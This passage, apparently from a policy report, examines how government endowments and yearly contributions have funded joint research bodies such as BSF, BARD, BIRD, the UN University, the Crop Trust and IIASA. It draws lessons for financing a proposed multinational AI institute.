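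BIRD's history gives little reason to think that an endowment is the fastest way to open an institute. According to BIRD Foundation's *Partnering for Progress* (2007), the two governments formed a joint committee on trade and investment in July 1974, signed the agreement in March 1976 and established the foundation in May 1977, after Congress had approved the money. Itzhak Yaakov, the Israeli chief scientist who proposed BIRD, recalled that the idea was easy and the debate was about who would control the technology and the intellectual property. A shared AI institute would face the same debate among more governments.

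### What happened to BARD's grants

BARD is unusually open about its decline. Its *Statistical Data* (2023) gives the budget it approved for research projects each year since 1979, and the table below shows six of those years.

| Year | Research budget | In 1979 dollars | Average grant | In 1979 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $9.4 million | $8.3 million | $172,000 | $153,000 |
| 1990 | $9.5 million | $5.4 million | $230,000 | $132,000 |
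| 1997 | $11.0 million | $5.2 million | $308,000 | $146,000 |
| 1999 | $6.2 million | $2.8 million | $263,000 | $120,000 |
| 2010 | $7.0 million | $2.5 million | $300,000 | $105,000 |
| 2022 | $6.1 million | $1.6 million | $309,000 | $80,000 |

Between 1980 and 2022 the research budget fell by 81% in real terms. The average grant roughly halved, and the number of grants fell from about 55 a year to about 20. The 1980 budget was unusually high, but the fall measured from 1979 is still 76%.

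Inflation explains most, but not all, of this fall. If BARD had gone on approving $9.4 million every year, inflation alone would have cut the budget's value by about 71%. The rest of the fall came because BARD also approved fewer dollars, as interest income and yearly government supplements changed.

BARD long protected the size of its grants by making fewer of them, and in 1996 the average grant was still worth almost as much as in 1979. Since then the average has mostly stayed close to $300,000 while prices have risen by 87%. By the price index in BARD's table, the three foundations would have needed about $900 million in 2022 to match what their $320 million could buy in 1984.

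Small grants can also drive away good applicants. The Economic Strategy Institute put the average BSF grant at about $140,000, compared with roughly $500,000 at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Some Israeli researchers had withdrawn from BSF projects after winning larger European grants, because European rules didn't let them keep both. The institute was arguing for more BSF funding, so it had reason to stress such cases, but a researcher who had to choose would probably take the larger grant.

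In June 2026 BARD's board approved $13.2 million for research, fellowships and workshops, which BARD says is the most in twenty years and about 40% more than usual. The total covers more than the research budgets in the table, so the two aren't directly comparable. BARD did not explain where the extra money came from. Applications had almost doubled, and BARD could fund only 26 of 144 research proposals.

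### Who pays the interest?

BSF gets an unusually large amount of money out of its endowment. In 2025 it spent $20.2 million on grants and $1.1 million on administration, according to slides by its deputy director (Haring, 2025). That is 21% of its $100 million capital, far more than a cautious investor earns in a year, and BSF has spent similar sums every year since at least 2022.

The most likely explanation is that the Israeli government pays BSF much more than a market rate of interest. Haring writes that the Bank of Israel and the accountant general, an official of Israel's finance ministry, hold the capital. BSF's slides from about 2006, *U.S.–Israel Binational Science Foundation*, put the yield at about $12 million a year and acknowledged that "practically" the Israeli government subsidised the foundation. Some of today's spending may come from reserves or gifts.

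Even with this help, the yield on BSF's endowment fell by 28% in real terms between 1995 and 2005, according to the older slides. It has since roughly kept up with prices. BSF spent $20 million on grants in 2022, worth about $13 million in 2005 dollars by BARD's price index, which is slightly more than the 2005 yield.

BIRD also earns a good rate on its endowment. It earned $10 million in interest in 2025, or 9% of the endowment, according to the BIRD Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2015, when ten-year American government bonds paid about 2%, it earned about 6%.

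So Israel, the host country, appears to pay part of BSF's budget every year through interest. Haring reports that Israeli researchers also receive 65–70% of the money in BSF's regular programme, and that until 1995 their American partners received only travel money. This seems a reasonable bargain between the two countries, but it makes BSF a misleading guide to what an endowment can pay for. At a 4% payout, a $100 million endowment would give an AI institute $4 million a year, a fifth of what BSF awards.

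### The matching trap

Equal shares make an endowment hard to top up. If each government will add only as much as the other, the total is twice the smaller offer. If Israel were willing to add $10 million and the United States $2 million, the foundation would get $4 million and Israel would keep $8 million it was ready to spend. Israel could pay the full amount anyway, but it would then own more than half of the new capital with only half the votes.

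Around 2012, Israel had set aside extra yearly money for the three foundations for 2012–2016, but the United States had not decided whether to match it. The foundations commissioned the Economic Strategy Institute's study to show what the American government would gain. The United States does not appear to have matched the endowments afterwards, and Haring's slides show that BSF's capital was still the same in 2025.

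When governments match each other's payments, a cut by one can also bring a cut by the other. In 1994 Israel agreed to match yearly American supplements of $2.5 million to BARD, but the supplement has been much smaller since 1998, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Binational Foundations*. BARD's research budget fell from $11.0 million in 1997 to $6.2 million in 1999. This $4.8 million drop is close to the $5 million a year BARD would have lost if both countries had stopped paying the supplement, though changes in interest rates or reserves may have contributed.

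Matched funding has worked better for programmes with a narrow purpose and a yearly budget. Congress authorised a US–Israel energy research centre in 2014 and funded it at $4 million a year. Israel approved the same amount in 2016. The centre, which BIRD runs, had received $60 million from the two governments by the end of 2025.

BIRD also runs programmes on energy, homeland security and cybersecurity that governments pay for separately, and these had brought in another $79 million since 2009. With the energy centre's money, that makes about $139 million, more than BIRD's whole endowment, though a dollar was worth far more when the governments paid into the endowment.

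The American and Israeli governments already owned an endowment with staff and a record of grants, and adding to it would have been administratively simple. Instead, they paid for programmes on subjects they specified, through ministries that could stop the funding. This is some evidence against the idea that governments find endowments appealing. An energy department, for example, has little reason to put its budget into a general fund that might spend the money on medical devices.

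### How the foundations coped

BSF saved money by accepting proposals in each field only every other year. Since 2001/02 it has alternated between health, life sciences and psychology one year and the exact, natural and social sciences the next, according to Jewish Virtual Library. The board has also chosen to give smaller grants so that it can fund a fairly high share of applicants, according to Tel Aviv University's *BSF Regular Research Grants*. In the 2025 round, the American and Israeli partners shared a maximum of $300,000 over four years.

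BSF also sought money from private donors. The slides from about 2006 describe a study of whether it could raise money in the United States. Most board members thought this was the only way to keep the programme effective. By about 2012 BSF was actively fundraising, which the Economic Strategy Institute called a distraction from BSF's main work. The campaign can't have changed much, since Haring still attributes the regular programme's funding to interest on the two governments' capital.

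BIRD earns income from grant repayments, which the other foundations have mostly lacked. It pays up to half the cost of a joint project, and the companies repay the grant only if the project earns revenue. By the end of 2025, BIRD had received $119 million in repayments, a quarter of its income to date, and $351 million in interest. In the past five years, repayments made up only about an eighth of its income.

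BARD began something similar in February 2026. It offered $1 million grants to groups of universities and companies, with the companies required to put in some of their own money. If a product sells, they owe BARD 3% or 5% of the revenue for up to ten years (BARD, 2026). An AI institute that licensed software could copy this, but one that published its AI safety research would have little to collect royalties on.

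BSF's largest new source of money was yearly government budgets. In 2012 it started a joint programme with the NSF, usually called NSF–BSF. The American researcher applies to the NSF, which reviews the proposal. If the NSF approves the proposal, it pays the American researcher, and BSF pays the Israeli researcher with money from the Israeli government. Neither country has to match the other's total.

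Israel's Council for Higher Education set aside $56 million over five years for the NSF–BSF programme, or about $11 million a year, according to JNS's *Council for Higher Education earmarks $56 million for joint US-Israel research program*. The Jewish Virtual Library reports that the NSF was expected to spend at least $25 million a year on the American side. Much of the gap comes from higher American salaries, overheads and tuition. If those figures are right, NSF–BSF is nearly twice the size of the endowed programme. Israel has since approved another five years with more money, according to Haring.

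The two programmes have also treated inflation differently. Bar-Ilan University's *Budget Increase for Israeli PIs in the NSF-BSF Programs* (2025) describes higher grant limits meant to offset inflation and changes in the dollar's value. The Israeli partner in an experimental NSF-BSF project can now receive up to $114,000 a year. In BSF's endowed programme, the two partners normally share at most $75,000.

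But NSF–BSF depends on what happens in Washington each year. Bar-Ilan University's *Quarterly overview of NSF-BSF programs* includes a letter BSF wrote to reassure researchers after changes at the NSF in 2025. BSF said the application process was "largely unchanged" but admitted that it couldn't predict what would come next. A US cut to the NSF's budget would directly reduce the number of joint projects, though it wouldn't affect the interest on BSF's endowment.

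Governments are still copying the NSF–BSF model. In July 2026 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) invited joint proposals under an agreement with BSF in which NEH funds the American researchers and BSF's side funds the Israelis (*Partnership Opportunity Notification*, 2026). Because each government pays for its own researchers, this arrangement avoids most arguments about fair return, but it would not contribute to a shared laboratory's rent or electricity.

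### The German and Indian endowments

Germany and Israel set up a similar body in 1986, the German–Israeli Foundation for Scientific Research and Development (GIF). Under its rules, the two countries' science ministries are equally responsible for its finances, management and decisions. GIF (2021) gives the endowment as €204 million, half from each country. Cogeril's *German-Israeli Foundation for Scientific Research and Development (GIF)*, a page on a website about German–Israeli cooperation, gives it as €211 million.

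Germany's half is therefore about €100 million, so its budget rules were evidently not an absolute barrier to endowing research abroad.

GIF is funded by interest on its endowment, so the years of very low European rates should have reduced its income. An endowment of €204 million earns about €10 million a year at 5% and only €2 million at 1%. For much of 2019 to 2021, ten-year German government bonds had negative yields. How much GIF lost depends on what it had invested in, and its yearly income from that period doesn't appear to be public.

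In 2021 GIF replaced its regular grants with a programme that has one broad topic per round. Narrowing the call is one way to manage on a smaller income, like BSF's alternating fields, but GIF may have had scientific reasons. In 2024 it offered joint projects up to €150,000 a year for two years, according to GIF.

GIF celebrated its fortieth anniversary in June 2026. Becker (2026), the president of Germany's main research funding agency, said at the event that the foundation had made more than 2,000 grants. The guests also discussed how to make it better known in Germany. Cogeril's *40th anniversary of GIF* reports that Gur Alroey, president of the University of Haifa, complained that Israeli researchers struggle to find German partners. So forty years of secure funding have not been enough to make the foundation well known in Germany, one of the two countries that own it.

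In 2009, the United States and India created a science and technology endowment of about $30 million, which supports joint projects that could lead to products. It suggests that the model can work without Israel as a partner, but it is very small. A 4% payout would cover about a tenth of the American budget for MAIRI.

### Were the foundations worth the money?

Most of the published evidence on what these endowments have achieved comes from the foundations themselves or from studies they commissioned. The Economic Strategy Institute wrote its study for the three foundations while they were seeking American money. BIRD still has the study on its website, but the evidence in it is about fourteen years old.

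The study claims that ten BARD projects costing $2 million brought the United States $1.7 billion in economic benefits. BARD had funded about 1,100 projects by then, so these ten are poor evidence of the typical project's return. The study also credits BSF with a "nearly infinite" return because its grantees developed isotopes for PET scans, which doctors use to find cancer. That estimate compares the grants with the whole PET market, which assumes that nobody would have developed the technology without BSF.

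It estimates that 18,000 to 50,000 jobs were created in the United States, and adds that the true number could be 200,000 or more. The basic method was to assume one job for every $200,000 of economic benefit, so the estimate depends on the benefit figures. The authors acknowledged that job numbers vary tremendously with the kind of investment. BARD now cites an outside review that found a return of 16 to 1, which would raise the same question of what researchers would have done without the grants.

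BIRD's repayments are better evidence because companies had to hand over money. They have repaid 29 cents for every dollar BIRD paid out, before adjusting for inflation, and 505 companies have repaid something. BIRD also reports $5.37 billion in direct sales from its projects. Some of the products sold would have reached the market without BIRD's money, but the repayments show that many projects produced something customers bought.

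The best single example in basic science is probably the 2004 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Two Israelis, Aaron Ciechanover and Avram Hershko, and an American, Irwin Rose, won it for discovering how cells mark proteins for destruction. BSF funded Hershko and Rose from 1979, and the Economic Strategy Institute says the prize resulted directly from a BSF project. The much longer list of laureates among BSF's grantees is weaker evidence, because a foundation that picks eminent scientists will often fund people who would have won prizes anyway.

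### Why a laboratory with many members is a different case

The US–Israel foundations show that governments can agree to endow joint research on the scale MAIRI would need. Their $320 million is slightly more than the $304 million that MAIRI's American budget would require, and 1984 dollars were worth much more than today's. The foundations have also outlasted many changes of government in both countries without new payments into their capital. This is somewhat encouraging for an institute whose main aim is to survive.

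Free-riding is much less of a problem with two governments than with ten. If either Israel or the United States had refused to pay for BSF in 1972, it would not have existed, whereas one of ten possible members can hope that the other nine will go ahead without its money. Equal votes also protect each government better when there are only two. Neither country can be outvoted on a board of five Americans and five Israelis, but a member of a ten-country institute could pay in its capital and then lose every important vote.

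The founders also had political reasons to pay. The Economic Strategy Institute describes the foundations' original aim as strengthening ties between the two countries by helping Israel's young technology community. Four of the five endowments in this section have Israel as a partner, and three have the same two owners, so they are closer to one or two independent examples than to five. They provide little evidence about whether Japan or Canada would endow an institute in California.

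A foundation that only makes grants can more easily give each country a fair return. BARD requires every project to include an American and an Israeli, and over its history Israeli institutions have received 53% of the money and American ones 47%. A laboratory's partners might get fellowships and access to its computers, but they couldn't expect to receive half of its payroll.

A foundation can also shrink with less damage than a laboratory. When BARD's income fell, it cut its grants from 55 a year to 20, and the scientists it turned down still had jobs at their universities. BSF can take applications from physicists only every other year. A laboratory that lost as much of its real income as BARD did would have to dismiss most of its researchers, and would still have to heat its building and replace its computers.

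## Have many governments ever filled a common endowment?

The United Nations University, the Crop Trust and the Tropical Forest Forever Facility have all asked many governments for capital, and none has reached its target. The university is the closest match to a shared AI institute because it does research and its founders planned an endowment from the start. They wanted $500 million, but by the end of 1997 governments had paid in $210 million, nearly half of it from Japan.

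### Japan's offer in 1973

In December 1972 the UN General Assembly decided to found the United Nations University. A central office would coordinate a network of institutes working on problems such as hunger and development, and there would be no ordinary students. The committee that drafted the charter thought the university would be unstable without an endowment "of significant size", and hoped the income would also support institutes in poorer countries.

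In January 1973 the Secretary-General asked every member government what it might give. The United Nations (1973) summarised the 21 replies received by September. Japan offered $100 million for the endowment, in five yearly instalments, and would also pay for the central office. Its conditions were that the office be in Tokyo and that others also contribute to the endowment.

None of the other 20 governments offered capital for the endowment. Most wanted to host an institute or to attach one they already had. Denmark listed seven candidates, including an acoustics laboratory, and Kuwait suggested an institute for petroleum studies. Chile and the Ivory Coast offered symbolic sums. The United States had "no present plans" to contribute, and suggested that American foundations, universities and citizens might want to.

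The university's charter allowed only voluntary contributions, so its members had no agreed shares, unlike the owners of the US–Israel foundations. In *The United Nations University*, the UN inspectors Bouayad-Agha, Kuyama and Münch (1998) listed what each government had paid by the end of 1997. The table groups their figures.

| Governments | Paid into the endowment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $100.0 million | 48% |
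| Finland, Macau, the Netherlands, Venezuela and Ghana, which each hosted an institute | $71.7 million | 34% |
| 33 others | $38.8 million | 18% |

Of the 33 others, Britain gave the most, at $9.5 million. Of all the governments on the list, 24 gave less than $1 million each, for a combined $3.2 million. Uruguay gave $2,500. The United States gave nothing to the endowment, though it had given $47,450 for a specific programme. Private donors, chiefly the Sasakawa Foundation in Japan, brought the total to about $220 million.

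These figures partly support Zhang and colleagues, who thought endowments posed few barriers to foreign governments. Thirty-nine governments paid into this one, but most gave so little that it hardly affected what the university could do.

By 1997, governments had paid 96% of what they had pledged to the endowment, although Ghana had paid less than half of its pledge. A United Nations audit lists Algeria and Sudan among the governments that pledged or paid around 1980, but they are not in the inspectors' list, so they presumably never paid.

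### Why the others held back

James Hester, an American who was the university's first rector, spent much of his five years in Tokyo asking governments for money. He and a vice-rector toured capitals, and the university held introductory events in about twenty cities. They raised almost $45 million from 36 countries, apparently not counting Japan's $100 million.

Hester thought Japan's generosity was part of the problem. Other countries admired and envied its economic success, and some assumed that the university could get all the money it needed from Tokyo. Many people also did not realise that the university could spend only the income from its endowment. In its first year it had one instalment of $20 million, which at a 5% payout gives $1 million to run a headquarters and a worldwide programme.

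This looks like the free-riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described, with Japan as the large country that pays anyway. The Japanese government tried to prevent it by making its offer conditional on contributions from others, but it set no minimum, so a few small gifts satisfied the condition.

The university's name also caused trouble. Hester and the chairman of its council visited the Shah of Iran in the winter of 1974–75 but secured no contribution. Hester later heard that the Shah had lost his enthusiasm for university students and hadn't understood that this university would have none.

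Hester called Washington the university's greatest failure. The administration supported a contribution, but Congress had capped total US funding for UN bodies, so any money for the university would have come out of American payments to agencies such as UNICEF. The White House budget director, James Lynn, listened to Hester's case for an hour and replied that the university had two things wrong with it, "United Nations" and "University", and that neither was popular in Congress.

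Such a limit makes a large single payment especially difficult. MAIRI would not have shared the UN's unpopularity, but its partners' parliaments have spending limits too.

Hester was explaining his own fundraising record, so he had some reason to stress obstacles outside the university. Bouayad-Agha and colleagues found in 1998 that the university had done its job reasonably well but had little visibility and limited influence on governments. This record may not have impressed countries that had waited to see results before giving.

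The endowment also didn't free Japan from yearly payments. By 1997 Japan had given another $38 million towards running costs, two-thirds of what all governments had paid for that purpose.

### Capital for an institute at home

In the 1980s the university found that governments would pay to host an institute. Finland paid $25 million into the endowment and got an institute for development economics, which opened in Helsinki in 1984. The Netherlands paid $16 million and got one on new technologies in 1990, and Macau paid $20 million and got one on software in 1992. Portugal and China gave about $5 million each, probably also for the Macau institute, since Portugal then governed the territory and China was due to take it over.

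Bouayad-Agha and colleagues thought the new institutes could be seen as "an expedient if not opportunistic" way to attract capital. The hosts had earmarked their money, so it did not help the Tokyo office or the institutes in poorer countries. The inspectors suggested asking the hosts to let the university manage all the income centrally, or having donors pass on a fixed percentage to an institute in a developing country.

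The university still divides the income from the common endowment among its endowed institutes in proportion to the capital given for each, according to its latest budget (UNU, 2025). The Tokyo office has passed on a little of its own share, including $150,000 over two years for the institute in Ghana. Otherwise the common endowment is in effect about ten separate endowments invested in one portfolio.

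This is a good bargain for a partner government, because an institute in its own country spends the income from the government's capital, and the government also gets the UN's name. MAIRI couldn't have offered that fair return with a single laboratory at an American university.

UNU expects $35.9 million from the endowment over 2026 and 2027, which is 30% of its budget. It plans to withdraw 4.5% of the fund's five-year average value each year, so that average must be about $400 million. So after half a century of gifts and investment gains, the fund has probably not reached the $500 million its founders wanted, even before adjusting for inflation.

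Governments also became less willing to endow institutes. According to UNU, early hosts could make generous capital grants, but later ones could commit only to fixed-term support. Institutes without much capital are harder to manage and more exposed when donors change their priorities. UNU's governing council has urged caution about opening more institutes unless the host provides a significant endowment.

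An AI institute may soon test that policy. In December 2025, UNU was in advanced talks with the Italian government about an institute in Bologna. UNU didn't say whether Italy would endow it.

### The seed banks

The Crop Trust pays for collections of seeds and other plant material that breeders need to develop new crops. The best known is the vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Keeping seeds cold costs about the same every year and has to continue indefinitely, so it suits an endowment better than most AI research does.

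The Reuters correspondent Doyle reported in *Doomsday Vault keepers move to lock up more funding* that the trust's long-term target was $850 million. At a fundraising event, the United States pledged $60 million over five years, Germany $27 million and Australia $4 million. A May 2016 AgFunderNews headline, *The Crop Trust Raises $300m of $850m Target to Safeguard Global Biodiversity*, suggested that the trust had raised more than a third of its target.

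By the end of 2024, more than eight years later, the endowment had still received only $297 million in contributions, according to the Crop Trust's *How Does the Endowment Fund Work?*. The $300 million in the headline must have included pledges or money for other purposes. With investment gains, the fund was worth $357 million, about 42% of the target.

Donors had not lost interest either. The endowment received a record $37.7 million in 2024, and the Crop Trust thanked the governments of Germany, Norway, Britain and the United States, along with a seed company and two prize-winning scientists. At that rate, collecting $850 million in contributions would take another fifteen years.

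The trust spends up to 4% of the fund's average value each year. A fund of $357 million therefore allows spending of about $14 million a year, and $850 million would allow $34 million.

Donors have given the Crop Trust more for projects with an end date than for its endowment. By June 2026 it had received $360 million for these projects, including $86 million from Norway (Crop Trust, 2026). Some of the projects may have been urgent, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the two governments behind the US–Israel foundations made a similar choice.

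The trust depends much less on one government than the UN University did. The United States' pledge, if fully paid, made up a fifth of what the endowment had received by the end of 2024. Norway hosts the vault and Germany hosts the trust's offices, but the United States and Britain gave capital without hosting either. Nobody had offered to cover most of the cost at the start, which may have made it harder for governments to assume that their money wasn't needed.

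### Lending the capital instead

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Brazil launched in November 2025, asks governments for loans. Governments would lend at low interest and private investors at market rates, according to the Norwegian Government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*. The facility will invest the money, and the returns left after interest can go to tropical countries as payment for forest they keep standing.

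Brazil wants $25 billion from governments and hopes this money will persuade private investors to lend another $100 billion. *STATEMENT* (2025), from the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, gives a first goal of $10 billion from governments and philanthropies.

At the launch, 53 countries endorsed the facility, and the organisers of COP30, the climate summit in Belém, counted more than $5.5 billion in announced funding. According to WRI, the total later reached $6.7 billion, with Brazil, Indonesia, France, Germany and Norway as the main lenders. In June 2026 Luxembourg pledged more than €50 million and agreed to host the investment fund (plansfortheplanet, *First TFFF pledges since COP30 but the UK keeps things interesting*). Britain had helped design the facility but did not announce its own loan of £400 million until September 2026. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) welcomed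 the loan as a vote of confidence.

These pledges add up to about $7.3 billion, or 29% of what Brazil wants from governments, but much less of it is firm. Soon after the launch, the reddmonitor blog post *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion* pointed out that Brazil and Indonesia had committed $1 billion each, and that almost nothing else was certain. Both are tropical forest countries, so they could receive payments from the fund. France's offer of up to €500 million by 2030 also had conditions, according to SDG News.

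Norway made the largest pledge, up to $3 billion over ten years. It required the facility to secure about $10 billion by the end of 2026, and the news site TerraDaily (2025) reported that this had to come from other donors. Norway also limited its share to 20% of the total, so the facility would need $12 billion from others to receive all $3 billion.

By early September the others had pledged about $4.3 billion. Unless those pledges have since more than doubled, Norway will have to relax its deadline or withhold its money. Norway's conditions are much stricter than Japan's were in 1973, because they specify an amount and a date. They give other governments a reason to contribute, but could also leave the facility with nothing from its largest supporter.

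A loan is much cheaper for a government than a gift of the same size. If Britain borrows at an interest rate two percentage points higher than the facility pays, its £400 million loan will cost it about £8 million a year. The government also takes the risk that the investments do badly and the facility can't repay. So the $7.3 billion isn't comparable with the $297 million that donors gave outright to the Crop Trust.

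The Crop Trust has also taken out a loan and invested the money in a separate fund, which was worth €38.6 million at the end of 2025. It planned to repay what it still owed early in 2026 and said the gains would then go into its endowment.

An AI institute could copy this. If governments lent MAIRI $304 million at 3% interest and the fund earned 7%, the institute could spend the difference of about $12.2 million, which is almost exactly what the American commission wanted. But spending all of it would leave nothing to cover inflation, and after a 30% fall in the markets the fund would be worth about $90 million less than it owed.

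### The World Health Organization's $50 billion idea

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), which lost its largest donor. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, raised the idea of a $50 billion endowment, which would yield $1.5–2.5 billion a year, according to Devex's *WHO chief eyes idea of a $50B endowment fund*. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, so that income could have covered most or all of it.

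China Daily (2025) reported in February that Tedros gave no details of how WHO would create the fund and admitted that it was "not going to be an easy task". The example he cited, the Wellcome Trust, is a British charitable foundation whose endowment was not filled by governments.

The plan doesn't appear to have gone further, and no government is known to have pledged capital. In May 2025 WHO's members agreed to raise their yearly dues by 20%, the same increase they had approved for the previous budget (WHO, 2025). Switzerland, Sweden, Qatar and others also promised more than $170 million in voluntary contributions for 2025–2028 (FBC News, 2025), about a third of one per cent of $50 billion. China separately pledged $500 million.

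None of this made up for the loss. WHO cut its planned budget by 21%, according to Think Global Health, and the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The members clearly knew that WHO needed steadier funding, and they chose larger assessed contributions, which WHO could use at once. An endowment of $170 million would have yielded about $7 million a year.

### Bulgaria's "endowment" for AI

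INSAIT, an AI research institute in Sofia, has a reported endowment of $100 million from the Bulgarian government. It opened in 2022 in partnership with two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Digital Watch's *AI centre launched in Bulgaria with Amazon, Google, DeepMind support* lists the $100 million alongside about $14 million from companies and entrepreneurs.

The $100 million is almost certainly a budget. *Bulgaria invests 170 million BGN in artificial intelligence*, from the country's public broadcaster, BNT, describes it as 170 million leva over ten years, then worth roughly $100 million. That is about $10 million a year, more than twice what a permanent endowment of the same size would yield at a 4% payout.

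Bulgaria is also the only government on the list of funders. The Swiss universities contribute their expertise and reputation, but there is no sign that Switzerland pays. INSAIT shows that a fairly small country will pay for an AI institute on its own territory, but it is not evidence that governments will endow one together.

### Who gives, and what they get

| Fund | Target | Amount | Governments | Largest government's share | Time taken |
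|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN University | $500 million | $210 million paid by governments | 39 | Japan, 48% | 24 years, to 1997 |
| Crop Trust | $850 million | $297 million received, including private gifts | At least 5 | At least 20%, if the US paid its pledge | About 20 years, to 2024 |
| TFFF | $25 billion in government loans | About $7.3 billion pledged | 8 | Norway, 41% of pledges | 10 months, to September 2026 |
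| WHO | $50 billion | None known | None known | None | Proposed in 2025 |
| INSAIT | No common endowment | About $100 million, as a budget | 1 | Bulgaria, 100% | Ten-year budget |

These endowments often have one dominant donor, but not always. The more striking pattern is that the capital often came from governments with something to gain at home. Japan got the UN University's headquarters, Finland and the Netherlands got institutes, and Brazil and Indonesia have forests that the TFFF could pay for. The American and British gifts to the Crop Trust are the best counterexamples.

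Governments have promised far more in loans than in gifts, and much faster. Even if lending costs governments two cents a year per dollar, $7.3 billion in loans would cost them about $146 million a year, nearly four times the Crop Trust's best year for gifts. But most of the lenders haven't yet handed over the money, and protecting forests has a political appeal that an AI institute may lack. The WHO proposal never got as far as a formal request to governments, so it isn't evidence of what they would have given.

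Five cases this different can't establish a rule. The UN University began when few countries were rich enough to give much, and its work had no obvious commercial value. Governments might pay more for AI research because they expect it to help their own companies, but they might also prefer to spend that money at home for the same reason.

The most useful figure for MAIRI is probably the $38.8 million that 33 governments gave the UN University without hosting one of those five endowed institutes, though a few of them, such as Portugal and China, probably also had an institute in mind. A dollar was worth more then, but the sum is about an eighth of the $304 million endowment that MAIRI's American budget would need. If MAIRI's partners gave in the same way, the United States would have to provide nearly all the capital.

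## What happens when a partner country stops paying?

Most shared institutes depend on yearly payments, which a member can stop much faster than the institute can close a laboratory or lay off staff. None of the organisations in the cases below shut down when a partner stopped paying, but some also lost other members or had to rely on their savings.

### How the money fails

A partner's money can fail to arrive in several ways, and in some of them the partner never decides to leave.

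- Late payment: the government means to pay, but the money comes months after the salaries are due.
- A cut by parliament: the government stays a member, but its legislature approves less than it promised, or nothing.
- Withdrawal: the government leaves, usually after a notice period.
- Exclusion: the other members end a partner's participation for political reasons and give up its money.
- Sanctions: the partner wants to pay, but banks can't lawfully transfer the money or the institute can't lawfully accept it.
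- Currency loss: the partner pays the agreed sum in its own currency, which has fallen against the currency the institute uses for salaries.
- Earmarking: the partner pays as much as before but reserves the money for projects it likes, which leaves less for rent and permanent staff.

Late payment is easy to underrate, but it can cause an institute with no savings to miss its payroll. The news service PINA reported that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget by the time of the Bonn climate meetings.

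Making a contribution compulsory does not guarantee that a country will pay it. The UN assessed the United States at 22% of its regular budget for 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*. Inter Press Service reported that the United States had not paid its mandatory dues for 2025 and that the Secretary-General was urging it to settle the debt.

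### A $100 million institute loses its largest partner

Suppose an institute spends $100 million a year. About $70 million goes to permanent staff, buildings, electricity and long computing contracts. These costs are fixed, meaning the institute can't cut them quickly. The other $30 million goes to projects and fellowships. Of the five partners, one pays $40 million, two pay $20 million each and two pay $10 million each.

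If the largest partner leaves, income falls to $60 million. Even if the institute cancelled every project, it would still be $10 million short of its fixed costs.

With a reserve of $50 million, the institute could carry on as before for 15 months. If it stopped all project spending on the day the partner left, the reserve would last five years, but for most of that time it would be employing scientists who had no money for research. It could also spend $20 million to keep everything running for six months and then stop the projects. The remaining $30 million would cover the fixed costs for another three years.

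| Who leaves | Income left | Fixed costs of $70 million | How long a $50 million reserve fills the whole gap | Increase needed from each remaining partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 million partner | $90 million | Covered | 5 years | 11% |
| A $20 million partner | $80 million | Covered | 2 years 6 months | 25% |
| The $40 million partner | $60 million | $10 million short | 15 months | 67% |
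| The $40 million partner and a $20 million one | $40 million | $30 million short | 10 months | 150% |

The last column shows why one departure can lead to another. When the largest partner leaves, a government that used to pay $20 million has to pay $33 million to keep the institute as it was. Each of the four remaining governments would prefer the other three to cover the gap, and a finance ministry that already had doubts has a good excuse to leave as well.

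A notice period gives the institute more time. If the largest partner must announce its departure six months ahead and keeps paying until it leaves, the institute has 21 months from the announcement. Budgets and hiring in most countries work in yearly cycles, so that might be just enough time to find a replacement.

The institute would have to build the reserve first. If it set aside 5% of its income each year, it would need ten years to save $50 million, ignoring interest. Partners may also dislike seeing their money sit in a bank, and as the reserve grows, any one of them can more easily argue that the institute can manage with less.

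The institute can also lose income when a partner's currency falls, even if no partner leaves. If one of the $20 million partners pays in its own currency and that currency falls by a quarter, the institute loses $5 million a year, half of what it would lose if a small partner left.

### The United States leaves IIASA

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, lost its American government funding at the end of 1982. This is probably the closest precedent for a shared AI institute losing a dominant funder. Scientific organisations from twelve countries had founded IIASA in 1972 so that Eastern and Western researchers could work together on subjects such as energy and pollution. The fullest account is McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). McDonald worked at IIASA and relied mostly on American documents.

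Under the founding formula, the United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of the dues, and the other members split the rest evenly. The members were formally academies and similar bodies rather than governments. The National Academy of Sciences held the American membership, and the National Science Foundation supplied the money.

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, which chose to stop funding IIASA. That October the foundation's director told the secretary of state that it would not pay for membership beyond 1982 because of "budget stringencies and other priorities" (National Science Foundation, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA*, 1981). Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration cut it again for 1983, this time also citing national security. A British magazine had recently accused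 a Soviet official at IIASA of spying, which he denied. In March 1982 the president's science adviser confirmed the decision and also cited martial law in Poland.

The academy notified IIASA in April that it would leave at the end of the year, so the institute had roughly nine months' formal notice.

Former IIASA directors and other American supporters used the time to find a new member. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, took over the membership on 1 January 1983 and raised $1.15 million for that year, or 57% of the American dues. If the founding formula still applied, the government's withdrawal would have cost the institute about a third of its total dues, and the fundraising reduced that loss to about 14%. The Academy went on raising private money for the next decade, according to its *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

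The American withdrawal weakened support from other members. Britain's Royal Society left and gave the withdrawal as one of its reasons. A British engineering academy agreed to take the Royal Society's place but couldn't find the money. French support began a long decline. Soviet officials argued against paying if the United States did not, and their government decided to leave, but IIASA's Soviet chairman got the decision reversed.

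By 1987 IIASA's American member was paying about half of what it owed, and most of the Eastern European members had reduced their hard-currency payments in proportion. The council then rewrote the scale of contributions to match what members were actually paying. Israel may have similarly matched an American cut to BARD in the 1990s.

McDonald thinks IIASA would have been much less likely to survive those years if the two superpowers had been its only members. That seems right, though nobody can test it. IIASA's legal form also mattered. The American member was a private academy, so another academy could replace it when the government lost interest. If IIASA had been founded by a treaty between governments, the American seat would have been empty.

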